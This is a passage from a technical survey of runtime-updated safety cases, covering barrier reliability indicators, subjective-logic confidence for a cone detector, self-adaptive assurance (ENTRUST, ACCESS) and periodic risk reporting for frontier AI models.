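| Four calls, four failures | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.0222 |
| Ten calls, four failures | 0.095 | 0.286 | 0.0272 |

The product is the chance that the markings are obscured and the failover does not help. It rises by 52 per cent in the paper's update and by 78 or 118 per cent in the other two.

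The error is much larger over a longer period. Suppose the markings are obscured in 5 per cent of 1,000 runs and the barrier works only half the time, so it fails in 25 of 50 calls. Subtracting failures from runs gives 975 successes, and the updated estimate of the barrier's success rate is 999/1,032, or 97 per cent. If the operator also inferred obscured markings from the failures, as the example does, the product in the table would fall by over 90 per cent even though the true value had doubled.

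The example also errs toward caution by counting a late disengagement as a complete failure, although disengaging late is probably better than not disengaging. This error can't be relied on to cancel the phantom successes, which accumulate with every uneventful run.

The solution is to log each time a barrier is needed as well as each time it fails. The NASA rovers that Sljivo and colleagues describe come closer to this, with separate counts of detected position errors and of how often a wrong position degraded the rover's performance. For the taxiing aircraft, this would take some work because the camera network cannot be relied on to identify when the markings were obscured. Another sensor or people reviewing footage could identify those times instead.

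### How much ten runs can show

Even with perfect records, ten runs are weak evidence. If the barrier still worked 75 per cent of the time, the chance of four or more failures in ten runs would be about 22 per cent, so the drop to 0.714 could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent range for the barrier's reliability was 0.59 to 0.88 before the update and is roughly 0.57 to 0.84 after it.

Denney and Pai use full beta distributions to describe barriers, but their prototype passes only the means through the bow-tie diagram, so the risk estimate does not show this uncertainty. An operator would see a ratio of 1.49 without any sign that the data are also compatible with no change. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through to the final figure.

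The update also assumes a fixed p, but practical drift means that p has changed. The 24 successful tests describe the barrier before the operator relaxed it. Mixing them with the new runs pulls the estimate back towards the old value, especially if the barrier was well tested. If there had been 2,400 successes and 800 failures before deployment, the same ten runs would have moved the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.7495, making the drift almost invisible. An operator who knows that the barrier has changed should give the old tests less weight, or start the count again. Denney and Pai accept that this way of counting may suit only the early data and that engineers must keep checking its assumptions, but they do not say how to discount tests of a barrier that has since changed.

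Denney and colleagues also expect doubts about using such numbers for very rare accidents. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that overruns happen less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without one. The bow-tie diagram avoids this by multiplying the probabilities of more common events, but the estimate then depends on the diagram being correct. As in ReSonAte, the product will be too low if barriers fail together, and Denney and colleagues listed dependencies between barriers among the things still to add.

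Relative risk is easier to defend than absolute risk when the same errors affect the estimates before and after a change. If engineers have underestimated how often the brakes fail by a factor of ten in both estimates, the error largely cancels in the ratio. Errors in the barrier being updated do not cancel, and deciding whether the risk is below one in a million still requires the absolute figure. Denney and Pai mention conservative Bayesian inference, which makes pessimistic assumptions where prior evidence is thin, but they have yet to try it. The 2023 slides give a more modest aim: "The goal is insight, not numbers". That is the better way to read the method, because ranking barriers by how much they have degraded needs far less precision than certifying an accident rate.

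### Keeping the indicators and the argument in step

Adding indicators to a safety case can also introduce inconsistencies. The argument might rely on emergency braking although nobody measures it, or the operator might collect a number that supports no claim. Denney and Pai propose a formal condition to rule out both problems.

The first step is to give the argument the same shape as the bow-tie diagram. The argument begins with the claim that the risk of each accident is acceptable and works backwards through the causes. Each step includes claims that the barriers work well enough and that the causes are as rare as stated. Each of these claims contains a number that an indicator can check.

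The condition then uses two translations. One extracts the indicators from an argument, and the other builds a bare argument from a set of indicators. If we build an argument from a set of indicators and then extract its indicators, we must get the same set back. If we instead extract the indicators from an argument and build a new argument from them, the new one may omit reasoning that nobody can measure, but it must not contain anything that wasn't in the original.

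This condition is a sensible bookkeeping check that would catch a missing indicator for the brakes, but it would miss the phantom successes because the failover indicator is linked to the right claim and counts the wrong thing. The condition also doesn't yet cover changes to the bow-tie diagram itself, such as replacing a barrier, which an operator might well do after finding one that had drifted.

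Denney and Pai only outline the condition, as a basis for later work on AdvoCATE. The version they describe can calculate metrics over many runs. Besides the table of red and green indicators, it has a dashboard that ranks hazards by risk and barriers by reliability. The slope of the risk ratio is supposed to reveal drift, but support for trends was still in progress.

People still have to decide which safeguards they can safely relax and how to change the case. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney said a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities". In the 2024 proposal, the active parts are the indicators and the risk estimate, and the argument changes only when somebody edits it. The paper reports no trial with operating records and no regulator's view of the method. It says that anyone deploying the method would have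 to fit it into the safety management systems that aviation organisations already run.

### Work since 2024

Denney and Pai do not appear to have published a follow-up in 2025 or 2026. The closest publication from their centre is Brat's April 2025 overview of its assurance tools.

Records may not show clearly whether a particular run took place under the conditions being assessed, such as the wet runways at dusk in low visibility in the taxiing example. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of learned components, addresses this by dividing each piece of evidence among the possible situations according to how likely each one is. A run with a 70 per cent chance of low visibility would count as 0.7 of a run in the estimate for low visibility. The method then combines the estimates for separate situations into an overall risk, a step that Denney and Pai left for later.

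The same idea could help with barriers that were not needed during a run. If engineers treated "markings obscured" as a separate situation, a run with clear markings would barely change the estimate for perception failover. They would still need a way to judge after each run how likely it was that the markings had been obscured.

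## A cone detector whose safety argument loses confidence after violations

In a 2026 paper, Herd and Heinemann of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich apply runtime evidence directly to the claims in a safety argument, rather than to a bow-tie diagram as Denney and Pai do. Herd and Heinemann attach a safety performance indicator to a claim about a neural network that detects traffic cones, and recalculate confidence in the claim after every ten video frames. Confidence rises slowly while the indicator stays within its threshold and drops immediately when the indicator crosses it.

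### Confidence in three parts

The method uses subjective logic, which represents confidence in a claim as an opinion. An opinion includes three numbers that sum to 1: belief (b) that the claim is true, disbelief (d) that it is false, and uncertainty (u) for what the evidence has not settled. It also includes a base rate (a), the probability someone would give the claim without any evidence, which is usually 0.5.

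If r observations support the claim and s count against it, the opinion is:

b = r/(r + s + W)

d = s/(r + s + W)

u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, usually 2, and a larger W means more evidence is needed to reduce the uncertainty. If a claim has passed 16 of 18 checks and W is 2, the denominator is 20, so b = 0.8, d = 0.1 and u = 0.1. The claim's overall probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, that is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85.

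An opinion holds the same information as the beta distributions that Denney and Pai use, but expresses missing evidence as a separate number, the uncertainty, which is 1 for a claim that nobody has checked.

Subjective logic is related to Dempster–Shafer theory, which several earlier proposals used to calculate confidence in safety arguments. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) explains the theory with a noisy sensor pointed at a traffic light. The sensor's evidence might put some weight on red, some on "red or yellow" and some on all three colours. Belief in a statement is the total weight that supports it, and its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The claim in the example above has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 0.9, and the gap of 0.1 is the uncertainty.

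### How opinions pass up an argument

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) matches each kind of link in an argument to a calculation. If a parent claim needs all its sub-claims and they are independent, their probabilities are multiplied. If several independent sources address the same claim, "cumulative fusion" combines them, effectively by adding up their counts. Dependent sources are averaged instead, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

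The link itself can also be weak. Even if every sub-claim is true, the parent may be false because the argument left something out. Engineers therefore supply two more opinions, one about the parent claim (C) if the premise (P) is true and one if it is false. In terms of probabilities:

P(C) = P(P) × P(C | P) + [1 − P(P)] × P(C | not P)

The cone detector's argument has one branch about the model and another about the data. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model claim has a probability of 0.85 and the data claim 0.90, so the probability that both hold is 0.765. If the parent claim has a probability of 0.95 when both hold and 0.20 otherwise, its overall probability is 0.765 × 0.95 + 0.235 × 0.20, or about 0.77.

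Herd and colleagues treat assumptions in a similar way. Engineers can keep a claim conditional, as in "the detector works, given daylight", or combine their confidence in the claim with their confidence in the assumption. They must combine the two only once, or the same doubt will lower confidence at several levels.

The figures for the links are hard to find. Bloomfield and Rushby thought in their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that people could seldom credibly supply the full conditional distributions that Bayesian networks need. The same doubt applies to the 0.95 and 0.20 above, because no test of a cone detector would produce them.

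### The update rule

After each window of frames, the software counts the frames that met the indicator's threshold and those that violated it, and turns the counts into an opinion. It then updates the claim:

new claim opinion = ¬(indicator opinion) ⊠ (old claim opinion ⊕ indicator opinion)

The symbol ⊕ is cumulative fusion, so the first step adds the window's counts to the claim's. The symbol ¬ swaps belief and disbelief. The symbol ⊠ is the "refuting challenger" from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). It moves belief in the claim to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

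Herd and Heinemann describe the challenger in words, as shifting belief in proportion to the belief that the indicator was violated. The simplest formulas that fit are:

b′ = b × (1 − d_w)

d′ = d + b × d_w

u′ = u

Here b, d and u are the claim's values after fusion, and d_w is the window's disbelief.

Take the claim that passed 16 of 18 checks, and suppose that three of the next ten frames are violations. The window's disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. Fusion gives the claim 23 successes and 5 failures, so its belief is 23/30, or 0.767. The challenger then moves a quarter of that to disbelief, leaving 0.575. Suppose four windows without violations follow:

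| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Belief from adding counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Three violations in ten frames | 0.575 | 0.358 | 0.067 | 0.767 |
| First clean window | 0.681 | 0.269 | 0.050 | 0.825 |
| Second clean window | 0.745 | 0.215 | 0.040 | 0.860 |
| Third clean window | 0.788 | 0.179 | 0.033 | 0.883 |
| Fourth clean window | 0.818 | 0.154 | 0.029 | 0.900 |

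Without violations, the challenger has no effect and belief grows through fusion alone. In the earlier example, the three violations would lower the parent claim's probability from 0.77 to 0.61.

An engineer has to choose several settings:

| Setting | Value in the experiment | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Window length | 10 frames | Slower response, and a smaller penalty for the same few violations |
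| Share of cones missed that makes a frame a violation | 0.5 | Fewer violations |
| Prior weight, W | 2 | Uncertainty falls more slowly and penalties shrink |
| Base rate, a | 0.5 | Higher probability when evidence is scarce |

The engineer also decides how close a cone must be to count, which claims the indicator affects, and how much uncertainty to add to the test results at the start.

### The simulated construction zone

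The cone detector is part of a function that recognises motorway construction sites. It uses the object-detection network YOLOv8. Herd and Heinemann ran the detector in the CARLA driving simulator. In tests before the simulated drives, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66 per cent. These counts give a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers thought this uncertainty was too low, partly because they did not know how good the test data were, so they raised it by hand.

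In one drive, the network misread several cones, probably because some cones blocked others from view. Belief in the indicator dropped, and so did belief in the claim, which then slowly recovered. By the end of the drive, the claim had less belief than at the start, but also less uncertainty. In a second drive, belief rose during a stretch without violations. A third drive, at night, was too short to remove much of the uncertainty. The drives demonstrate how the rule behaves, but the researchers did not test whether low belief gave useful warning of danger, and they report no review by a regulator.

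The indicator depends on the simulator, which provides the position of every cone. A real car has no such record, so counting missed cones on the road would require a second sensor or people to label recordings afterwards. The alternative is a substitute measure, such as the number of low-confidence detections.

Like Denney and Pai's count of barrier successes, the indicator records successes even when there was nothing to do. It counts every frame without cones as a success, so an hour on an empty motorway would raise belief in the cone detector without testing it.

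The threshold is a more basic problem because a frame counts as a violation only if the network misses at least half the cones. A detector that found three of five cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and belief in the claim would rise towards 1. Its detection rate would be 60 per cent, far below the 95.66 per cent in the tests that supported the claim.

### Prompt reaction or a probability

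Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayesian updating, which here would mean just adding the counts. They argue that a violation should prompt corrective action at once, while its absence is only weak evidence of safety. In the table above, adding the counts lowers belief from 0.800 to 0.767 after three bad frames in ten, a drop that an operator might not notice.

The drawback is that belief now depends on the order of events. Suppose the claim from the example is checked over 100 frames, with three violations in one window and none in the other nine. Belief ends at 0.894 if the window with violations comes first and at 0.706 if it comes last, while adding counts gives 0.942 in either case. Some dependence on order is reasonable, since recent failures may mean that conditions have changed.

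The rule is harder to defend over the long run, because recovery slows as evidence accumulates. A violation removes a share of all the belief the claim has built up, while a clean frame adds one count to a growing total. If the researchers had kept the original test counts without adding uncertainty, one window with three violations would have cut belief from 0.956 to 0.716, and regaining the loss would have taken about 13,300 clean frames. With one violation in every 1,000 frames, belief would fall to about 12 per cent after 100,000 frames, although 99.9 per cent of the frames had passed. Short drives would not reveal this decline. One remedy is to discount old evidence. Herd and Heinemann suggest this for indicators that update rarely, but with this rule it seems necessary for every indicator.

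A system can react promptly to violations and still use probability. An operator could keep an honest estimate and act on it sooner, because missing a danger is worse than stopping needlessly. Or the model could allow for a changing failure rate, so that a cluster of violations would quickly outweigh the old record. The software could also respond directly to three violations in ten frames, without calculating belief. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid switching back and forth, but this delays the prompt reaction that justified the rule.

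### What the number means

Before any violation, the claim's belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of test cones that the network found (2,334 of 2,440), which differs from the probability that a claim about the network is true. The formula would give 0.956 whether the claim was that the network finds at least 90 per cent of similar cones, which this result makes almost certainly true, or at least 99 per cent, which it makes almost certainly false.

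Runtime updates then combine a share of cones with a share of frames, and the challenger lowers the result by an amount that reflects how urgently the designers want a reaction. The final value does not correspond to any single frequency.

To calibrate the belief, engineers would need an event to compare it with, such as whether the next window is free of violations. They could then fit a correction curve, as Ruchkin and colleagues did for their monitors. But a belief of 0.9 after 1,000 frames and the same belief after 100,000 frames would reflect very different records, so one curve would not work for both. Assuming that windows are independent adds another error. Ten consecutive frames may show the same cones behind the same lorry, but the method counts them as ten pieces of evidence, so uncertainty falls too fast. The researchers plan to model this correlation.

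For these reasons, the belief value in this scheme is better read as an alarm level than as a probability. It can be useful, but engineers should not multiply it by probabilities to calculate confidence in higher-level claims.

### The NASA study of confidence numbers

Researchers had doubts about such numbers before this method appeared. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example to reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable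 for the purpose.

In many of the counterexamples, good evidence obscures bad evidence. In one, a system has 21 hazards, and formal proofs support the claims that 20 of them have been eliminated. Graydon and Holloway supposed that one proof was worthless because somebody had entered the wrong premises. The technique averages over the hazards, so support for the claim of overall safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the argument still passed.

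They also merged 19 of the hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence, and reported that support fell to 0.079. This seems to be an arithmetic error, since 0.079 is the total for the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555. Relabelling the hazards would still change support a lot, but the argument would no longer fail the technique's test, which compares support with uncertainty.

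Another example used a Bayesian network for an argument that a system is safe because its hazards have been eliminated. Cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. The nine also included an early technique by Denney, Pai and Habli. When the NASA researchers supposed that a critical airspeed probe failed more often than the argument allowed, confidence mostly fell from "high" to "medium".

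The counterexample closest to the Fraunhofer method uses opinions and the same fusion formula. A proof gives 95 per cent belief that some software is correct, and a failed test gives 95 per cent disbelief. Fusing the two gives 49 per cent belief and 49 per cent disbelief. A weak code inspection that finds nothing wrong then raises belief to 51 per cent, although nobody has found out why the test failed.

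Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose a technique. They found little evidence that any of the twelve techniques could support a decision to put a critical system into service, though they did not conclude that the underlying mathematics was wrong. The empirical support consisted of an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They responded to the claim that an imperfect number is better than none by arguing that a number looks precise and may earn more trust than an equally untested verbal judgment.

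### Looking for doubts before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that these results are implausible and blame the order in which the work was done. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, people first check that each claim follows from the ones below it and search for defeaters, doubts that could overturn a claim. They must refute each defeater, change the case to deal with it, or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Only then do they estimate probabilities, mainly to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. DARPA supported this work through ANSR, the successor to Assured Autonomy.

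Under this approach, the worthless proof would stop the assessment before anyone took an average. Barrett and colleagues explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that while a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it are unsupported, and their probabilities are meaningless.

To account for a hazard list that may be incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidence in the sub-claims by confidence that the list is complete. If confidence in the sub-claims is 90 per cent, the result is 89.9 per cent when confidence in completeness is 99.9 per cent, and 76.5 per cent when it is 85 per cent. They find the complaint about merging hazards contrived, because dividing a test campaign into ten parts would also lower confidence in each part. That reply works for test data but is weaker for hazards with separate proofs.

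Their defence succeeds mostly because it claims less for the probability. Some of their formulas are averages, and they accept that one weak sub-claim among many barely affects the result. People have to notice the weak sub-claim first, so the probability cannot make up for a careless review.

Others avoid numbers for the same reason. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) label each claim true, false or uncertain. In their example, a network that finds cracks in photographs matches human experts working from the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, and this one doubt makes the top claim uncertain. The researchers have not yet tried the method on real cases. Diemert proposes a language called Certus in which assessors use phrases such as "very high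 belief", and a belief can depend on the current value of an indicator. Such phrases suggest less precision than numbers, but somebody must still decide how to combine them.

### Whether the cone detector's method escapes

The Fraunhofer rule handles the failed software test well, and better than fusion alone does. If the test result enters as an indicator, the challenger cuts belief from 49 per cent to about 2 per cent, and the code inspection barely raises it.

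The improvement fades as clean evidence arrives. In the worked example, belief rose back above its starting value after four clean windows, or 40 frames, without anyone having to ask what caused the violations. If the cause was cones hiding one another, the network would still fail at the next site with the same layout. This is the masking that Graydon and Holloway objected to, except that it happens over time. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim would stay unsupported until somebody explained the failure, regardless of how many clean frames followed.

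If that standard applied to every bad frame, the claim would be permanently unsupported, because any detector misses some cones. The claim would have to state how many misses are tolerable, and only exceeding that limit would count as a defeater. Engineers could then use the Fraunhofer number to decide which claims to investigate first. They could also keep each breach open until a person resolved it, however many clean frames followed.

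The 2026 method also lacks the kinds of evidence that Graydon and Holloway wanted, such as evidence that different analysts get similar results and that accidents are more common when confidence is low. The researchers could start on the second fairly easily in CARLA by running several hundred drives through construction sites, as Hartsell and colleagues did for collisions in town, and checking whether the car hits more cones after belief has fallen.

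## Arguments that software rebuilds or rechecks when the system changes

The cone detector's software changes the confidence in a claim but not the evidence cited in the argument. In other schemes, software also replaces or rechecks the evidence when the system changes. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents one such scheme, called ENTRUST. Engineers write a template for the argument and fill in part of it before deployment, and software completes it during operation.

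ENTRUST is for self-adaptive software, which changes its own settings or swaps its components when conditions change. The system picks from options that engineers listed in advance, so software can check every option by calculation. The system does not retrain a neural network, and nobody can check all the networks that retraining might produce in this way.

### A template completed after a sensor fault

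The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same thing, such as salinity. The vehicle can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It has four requirements:

- It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels.
- Its sensors use no more than 120 joules over the same distance.
- Among the settings that satisfy both limits, it uses the one with the lowest cost, E + 200/v, where E is the sensors' energy use in joules over 10 metres and v is the speed in metres per second.
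- If the software finds no suitable settings within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the vehicle stops.

The template's top claim is that the system always meets its requirements. It is supported by the claims that the current settings meet the requirements and that the controller will find and apply new settings if something changes. Before the mission, engineers use a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, to show that the controller never gets stuck and always stops the vehicle when time runs out. This evidence holds for any settings, so the engineers add it to the argument straight away. Evidence for the other three requirements depends on how well the sensors are working at sea, so the engineers leave placeholders for it.

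In the worked example, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slows to one measurement a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the two sensors now take 18 measurements between them in that distance. Calinescu and colleagues calculate that 13 of these would be accurate enough, which is fewer than the 20 required.

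The software responds in five steps:

1. The monitor receives the new rate, sees that it differs from the stored one, and requests an analysis.
2. The analyser puts the new rate into a probabilistic model of the sensors. A second model checker, PRISM, calculates the expected measurements and energy use for 147 possible settings (seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds).
3. The analyser discards the settings that break either limit and picks the cheapest of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second.
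4. The controller switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and then adjusts the speed.
5. The software puts the new settings and PRISM's results into the placeholders, and stores this version of the argument with the earlier ones.

Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second, so the new pair would take about 28 measurements over 10 metres. The pair would use about 77 joules, plus the energy for switching.

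| Part of the argument | Before the mission | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Current settings | Placeholder | Sensors 1 and 2, 3.2 m/s |
| Enough accurate measurements | Placeholder | PRISM's result for these settings |
| Energy within the limit | Placeholder | PRISM's result for these settings |
| Lowest cost | Placeholder | PRISM's result for these settings |
| Vehicle stops if time runs out | Evidence from the first model checker | Unchanged |
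| Engineers have identified the ways the system can fail | Left to ordinary safety work | Unchanged |

This is a bigger update than a new probability or a live change of colour, because it changes the settings described in the argument and the evidence cited. The claims and the reasoning between them are still the ones the engineers wrote. The stored versions let an auditor see what justified the vehicle's settings at any moment. In systems under human supervision, an operator could also use the new version to decide whether to approve a major change.

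### Tests on the vehicle and a trading system

Calinescu and colleagues simulated a 2,100-second mission in which sensors degraded and recovered, and the software found suitable settings each time. With its original settings, the vehicle would have taken only 7 to 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres during the faults. The researchers also ran 30 trials for each of four vehicles, with three to six sensors, and varied the sensors' energy use and the weights in the cost formula. The software found suitable settings whenever they existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

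Checking the controller before deployment took several minutes for a typical property and less than 12 minutes for the slowest. In operation, checking all 147 settings took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, or under 10 milliseconds each, which leaves little time before the 2-second deadline. A fourth sensor would raise the number of settings to 315, and checking them could take more than 3 seconds even if each check took no longer. The vehicle might then stop after every fault, even when good settings were available. The researchers say this version suits systems with up to hundreds of options. They expect to extend it with faster methods, one of which had already cut the average time more than tenfold in many scenarios for a similar vehicle.

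The second application was a prototype of a foreign-exchange trading system, based on one that a European broker uses. It has six services, such as market data and order placement, and two suppliers for each, which makes 64 combinations. A run through the services must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take no more than 5 seconds. In one test, the reliability of a market data supplier fell from 0.976 to 0.9. The software replaced that supplier with one rated at 0.995, and the extra reliability also allowed the software to choose a faster but slightly less reliable analysis service. If the software finds no suitable combination within 2 seconds, it places no trade. Checking all 64 combinations took just under 2 seconds.

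Calinescu and colleagues conclude that ENTRUST generates valid assurance cases, based on their own review of the arguments' structure and evidence. They did not plant errors in the template or the probabilistic model to see whether anyone would notice, so the tests show only that the software fills in a good template correctly. They acknowledge that they still lacked the industrial evidence needed to approach a regulator, although industrial partners were using the method to plan future work.

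The analyser also uses the same probabilistic model to choose the settings and to produce the evidence for them, so the evidence is not an independent check on the choice. If the model overstates a sensor's accuracy, the vehicle may end up with bad settings and a completed argument that they are good.

### Rechecking the evidence and the logic

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for rechecking an argument whenever something it relies on changes. Engineers link each piece of evidence to the file it came from, such as a design model or a failure analysis, and write a rule that the file must satisfy. Software then runs the rules and marks the parts of the argument that fail. For example, if an engineer changes a component's failure rate in a spreadsheet, the software can find the claim that depended on the old figure.

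The software can also translate the argument into the language of Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to check its logic. ENTRUST has no equivalent. Its developers consider the argument formal because it is drawn in GSN, but the claims in a GSN diagram are usually ordinary sentences, and software cannot determine from the arrows whether one sentence supports another.

During operation, a prototype feeds live data into the linked files and periodically reruns the rules. Wei and colleagues insist that this checker should only report whether the assurance case still holds, and never control the vehicle. This avoids part of ENTRUST's independence problem, since the checker doesn't make the decisions it reports on. However, it can only show that evidence has failed, so somebody still has to find a replacement.

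The 2025 framework by Abeywickrama and colleagues is meant to combine design, operation and later changes in one process. So far they have built only the design stage, for the robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot must visit four points in a fixed order, measure the radiation at each, stay out of restricted areas and end its mission if the battery runs low. One model checker verifies the logic of the robot's controllers, for example that the robot visits the points in order. Another, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a restricted area.

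Engineers write a file of properties for PRISM to check. Whenever they save it, a plug-in runs PRISM, reads the results and generates a new argument diagram in the format of NASA's AdvoCATE tool. The argument always has the same simple structure, with a top claim that the robot satisfies the properties and a sub-claim for each property. Each sub-claim has the property's formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence.

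People still do much of the work:

- They write the models and the properties.
- They link the results of the logic checks to the argument by hand.
- After each argument is generated, they add the labels that later stages need, such as the condition to monitor and the cost of replacing the evidence.
- Under the plan for later changes, they would review the complex or high-stakes claims, while software reran the cheaper checks.

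The manual labels could become a nuisance, because the plug-in may discard them if it rebuilds the argument every time somebody saves the properties file. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not explain how it would preserve them. The trigger is also narrow, so an engineer who changed the model of the robot without saving the properties file would apparently keep the old argument.

Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have jointly published AI principles calling for assurance documents that evolve over a system's life. Abeywickrama and colleagues compared their own framework with these principles and judged that it fits, but no regulator has approved the framework. They leave learned components to future work.

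### A proposal for frontier AI models

In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed a similar system for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It would combine safety performance indicators with arguments that software can partly check. Both ideas come from work on self-driving vehicles. When an indicator or a fact about the model changed, the software would identify the affected claims and people would revise them. The worked example uses a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities.

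In an invented example, a developer claims that its model gives unskilled attackers little help because it solves fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. Software could check that the result came from the current version of the model and was below the limit. If someone later published a tool that raised the score to 25 per cent, the score would exceed the limit and the software would reopen the claim, even though the model itself had not changed. People would then have to decide whether to restrict access, add safeguards or argue that the new score was still acceptable.

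Software can recheck some parts of a frontier safety case more easily than others. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence, and the scope in which the case holds. Software can check a test score or confirm which version is in use, which covers much of the evidence and scope. It is much harder to check whether a low score on a hacking test means that a model is of little use to attackers.

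No AI developer appears to have adopted such a system by December 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has instead published periodic risk reports since February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a new one every three to six months. Between reports, the company publishes an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff draft the reports, and the chief executive and another senior official approve them. If the company's safeguards change between reports, readers will generally find out from the next one.

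The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles an assurance case. Its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, has eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, including one about experience with earlier models and one about the results of the company's alignment assessment. Before software could recheck this argument, people would have to decide which measurements bear on "very unlikely" and how bad they would have to be for the claim to fail.

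Outside reviews also happen at intervals. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework.

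One reason to reissue reports at intervals is that evidence can take a long time to gather. ENTRUST can check a new setting in milliseconds, but testing what a frontier model can do takes skilled people weeks or months. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Updating arguments faster would help with facts already available, such as a new score or incident, but it would not speed up the tests.

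The interval will matter more if models start to learn continuously in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that a model which can forget old abilities as it learns could also forget its safety training. A quarterly report might then describe behaviour that the model had lost weeks earlier.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that work on frontier safety cases concentrates on justifying the release of a finished model, whereas in other industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. On that view, software that kept a release argument up to date would still leave out the earlier decisions that made the model safe or unsafe.

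### When the template's reasoning no longer fits

In all these schemes, software can put fresh evidence into an argument but cannot detect when the argument no longer makes sense.

The underwater vehicle shows how this could happen. Its monitor handles only one sensor signal, a change in the measurement rate. Suppose growth on sensor 3 halves the share of its readings that are accurate, but the sensor still takes four a second. By the researchers' figures, the vehicle would then get only about 16 accurate measurements per 10 metres. Because the measurement rate would not have changed, the software would not start an analysis, and the argument would still contain evidence that the vehicle was taking at least 20 accurate ones.

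The nuclear robot provides a real example. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that radiation at the warning level always puts the robot into its slower "Caution" mode. The formula they list is:

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)]

Here, rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, sw = 1 means Caution mode, and F means "at some point". The formula requires only that the two are certain to occur together at least once. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy it. The separate logic checks cover the response to every radiation reading, so the robot may well behave correctly. But the plug-in would still present a "true" result for this formula as evidence, because it cannot compare the formula with what the engineers meant.

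Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a template for frontier AI from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The template's claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Software that checked only whether every claim had evidence would not detect this gap.

The researchers mostly leave these questions to people. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct and complete, and leave proving this to the wider assurance case. They suggest ways to learn the sensor model from records and update it in operation, which could catch the failing sensor if somebody chose to track accuracy. Wei and colleagues note that a proof about a model always needs a further argument that the model matches the real system. They want people to review the recorded results and repeat earlier steps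 where necessary. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument must be right, above all for the most severe risks.

These answers are reasonable, but they rely on people revisiting an argument that the software reports as sound. A busy engineer has little reason to reread a case in which every placeholder is filled and every check has passed. Scheduled reviews would help, and so would occasionally planting errors in the template to see whether reviewers find them.

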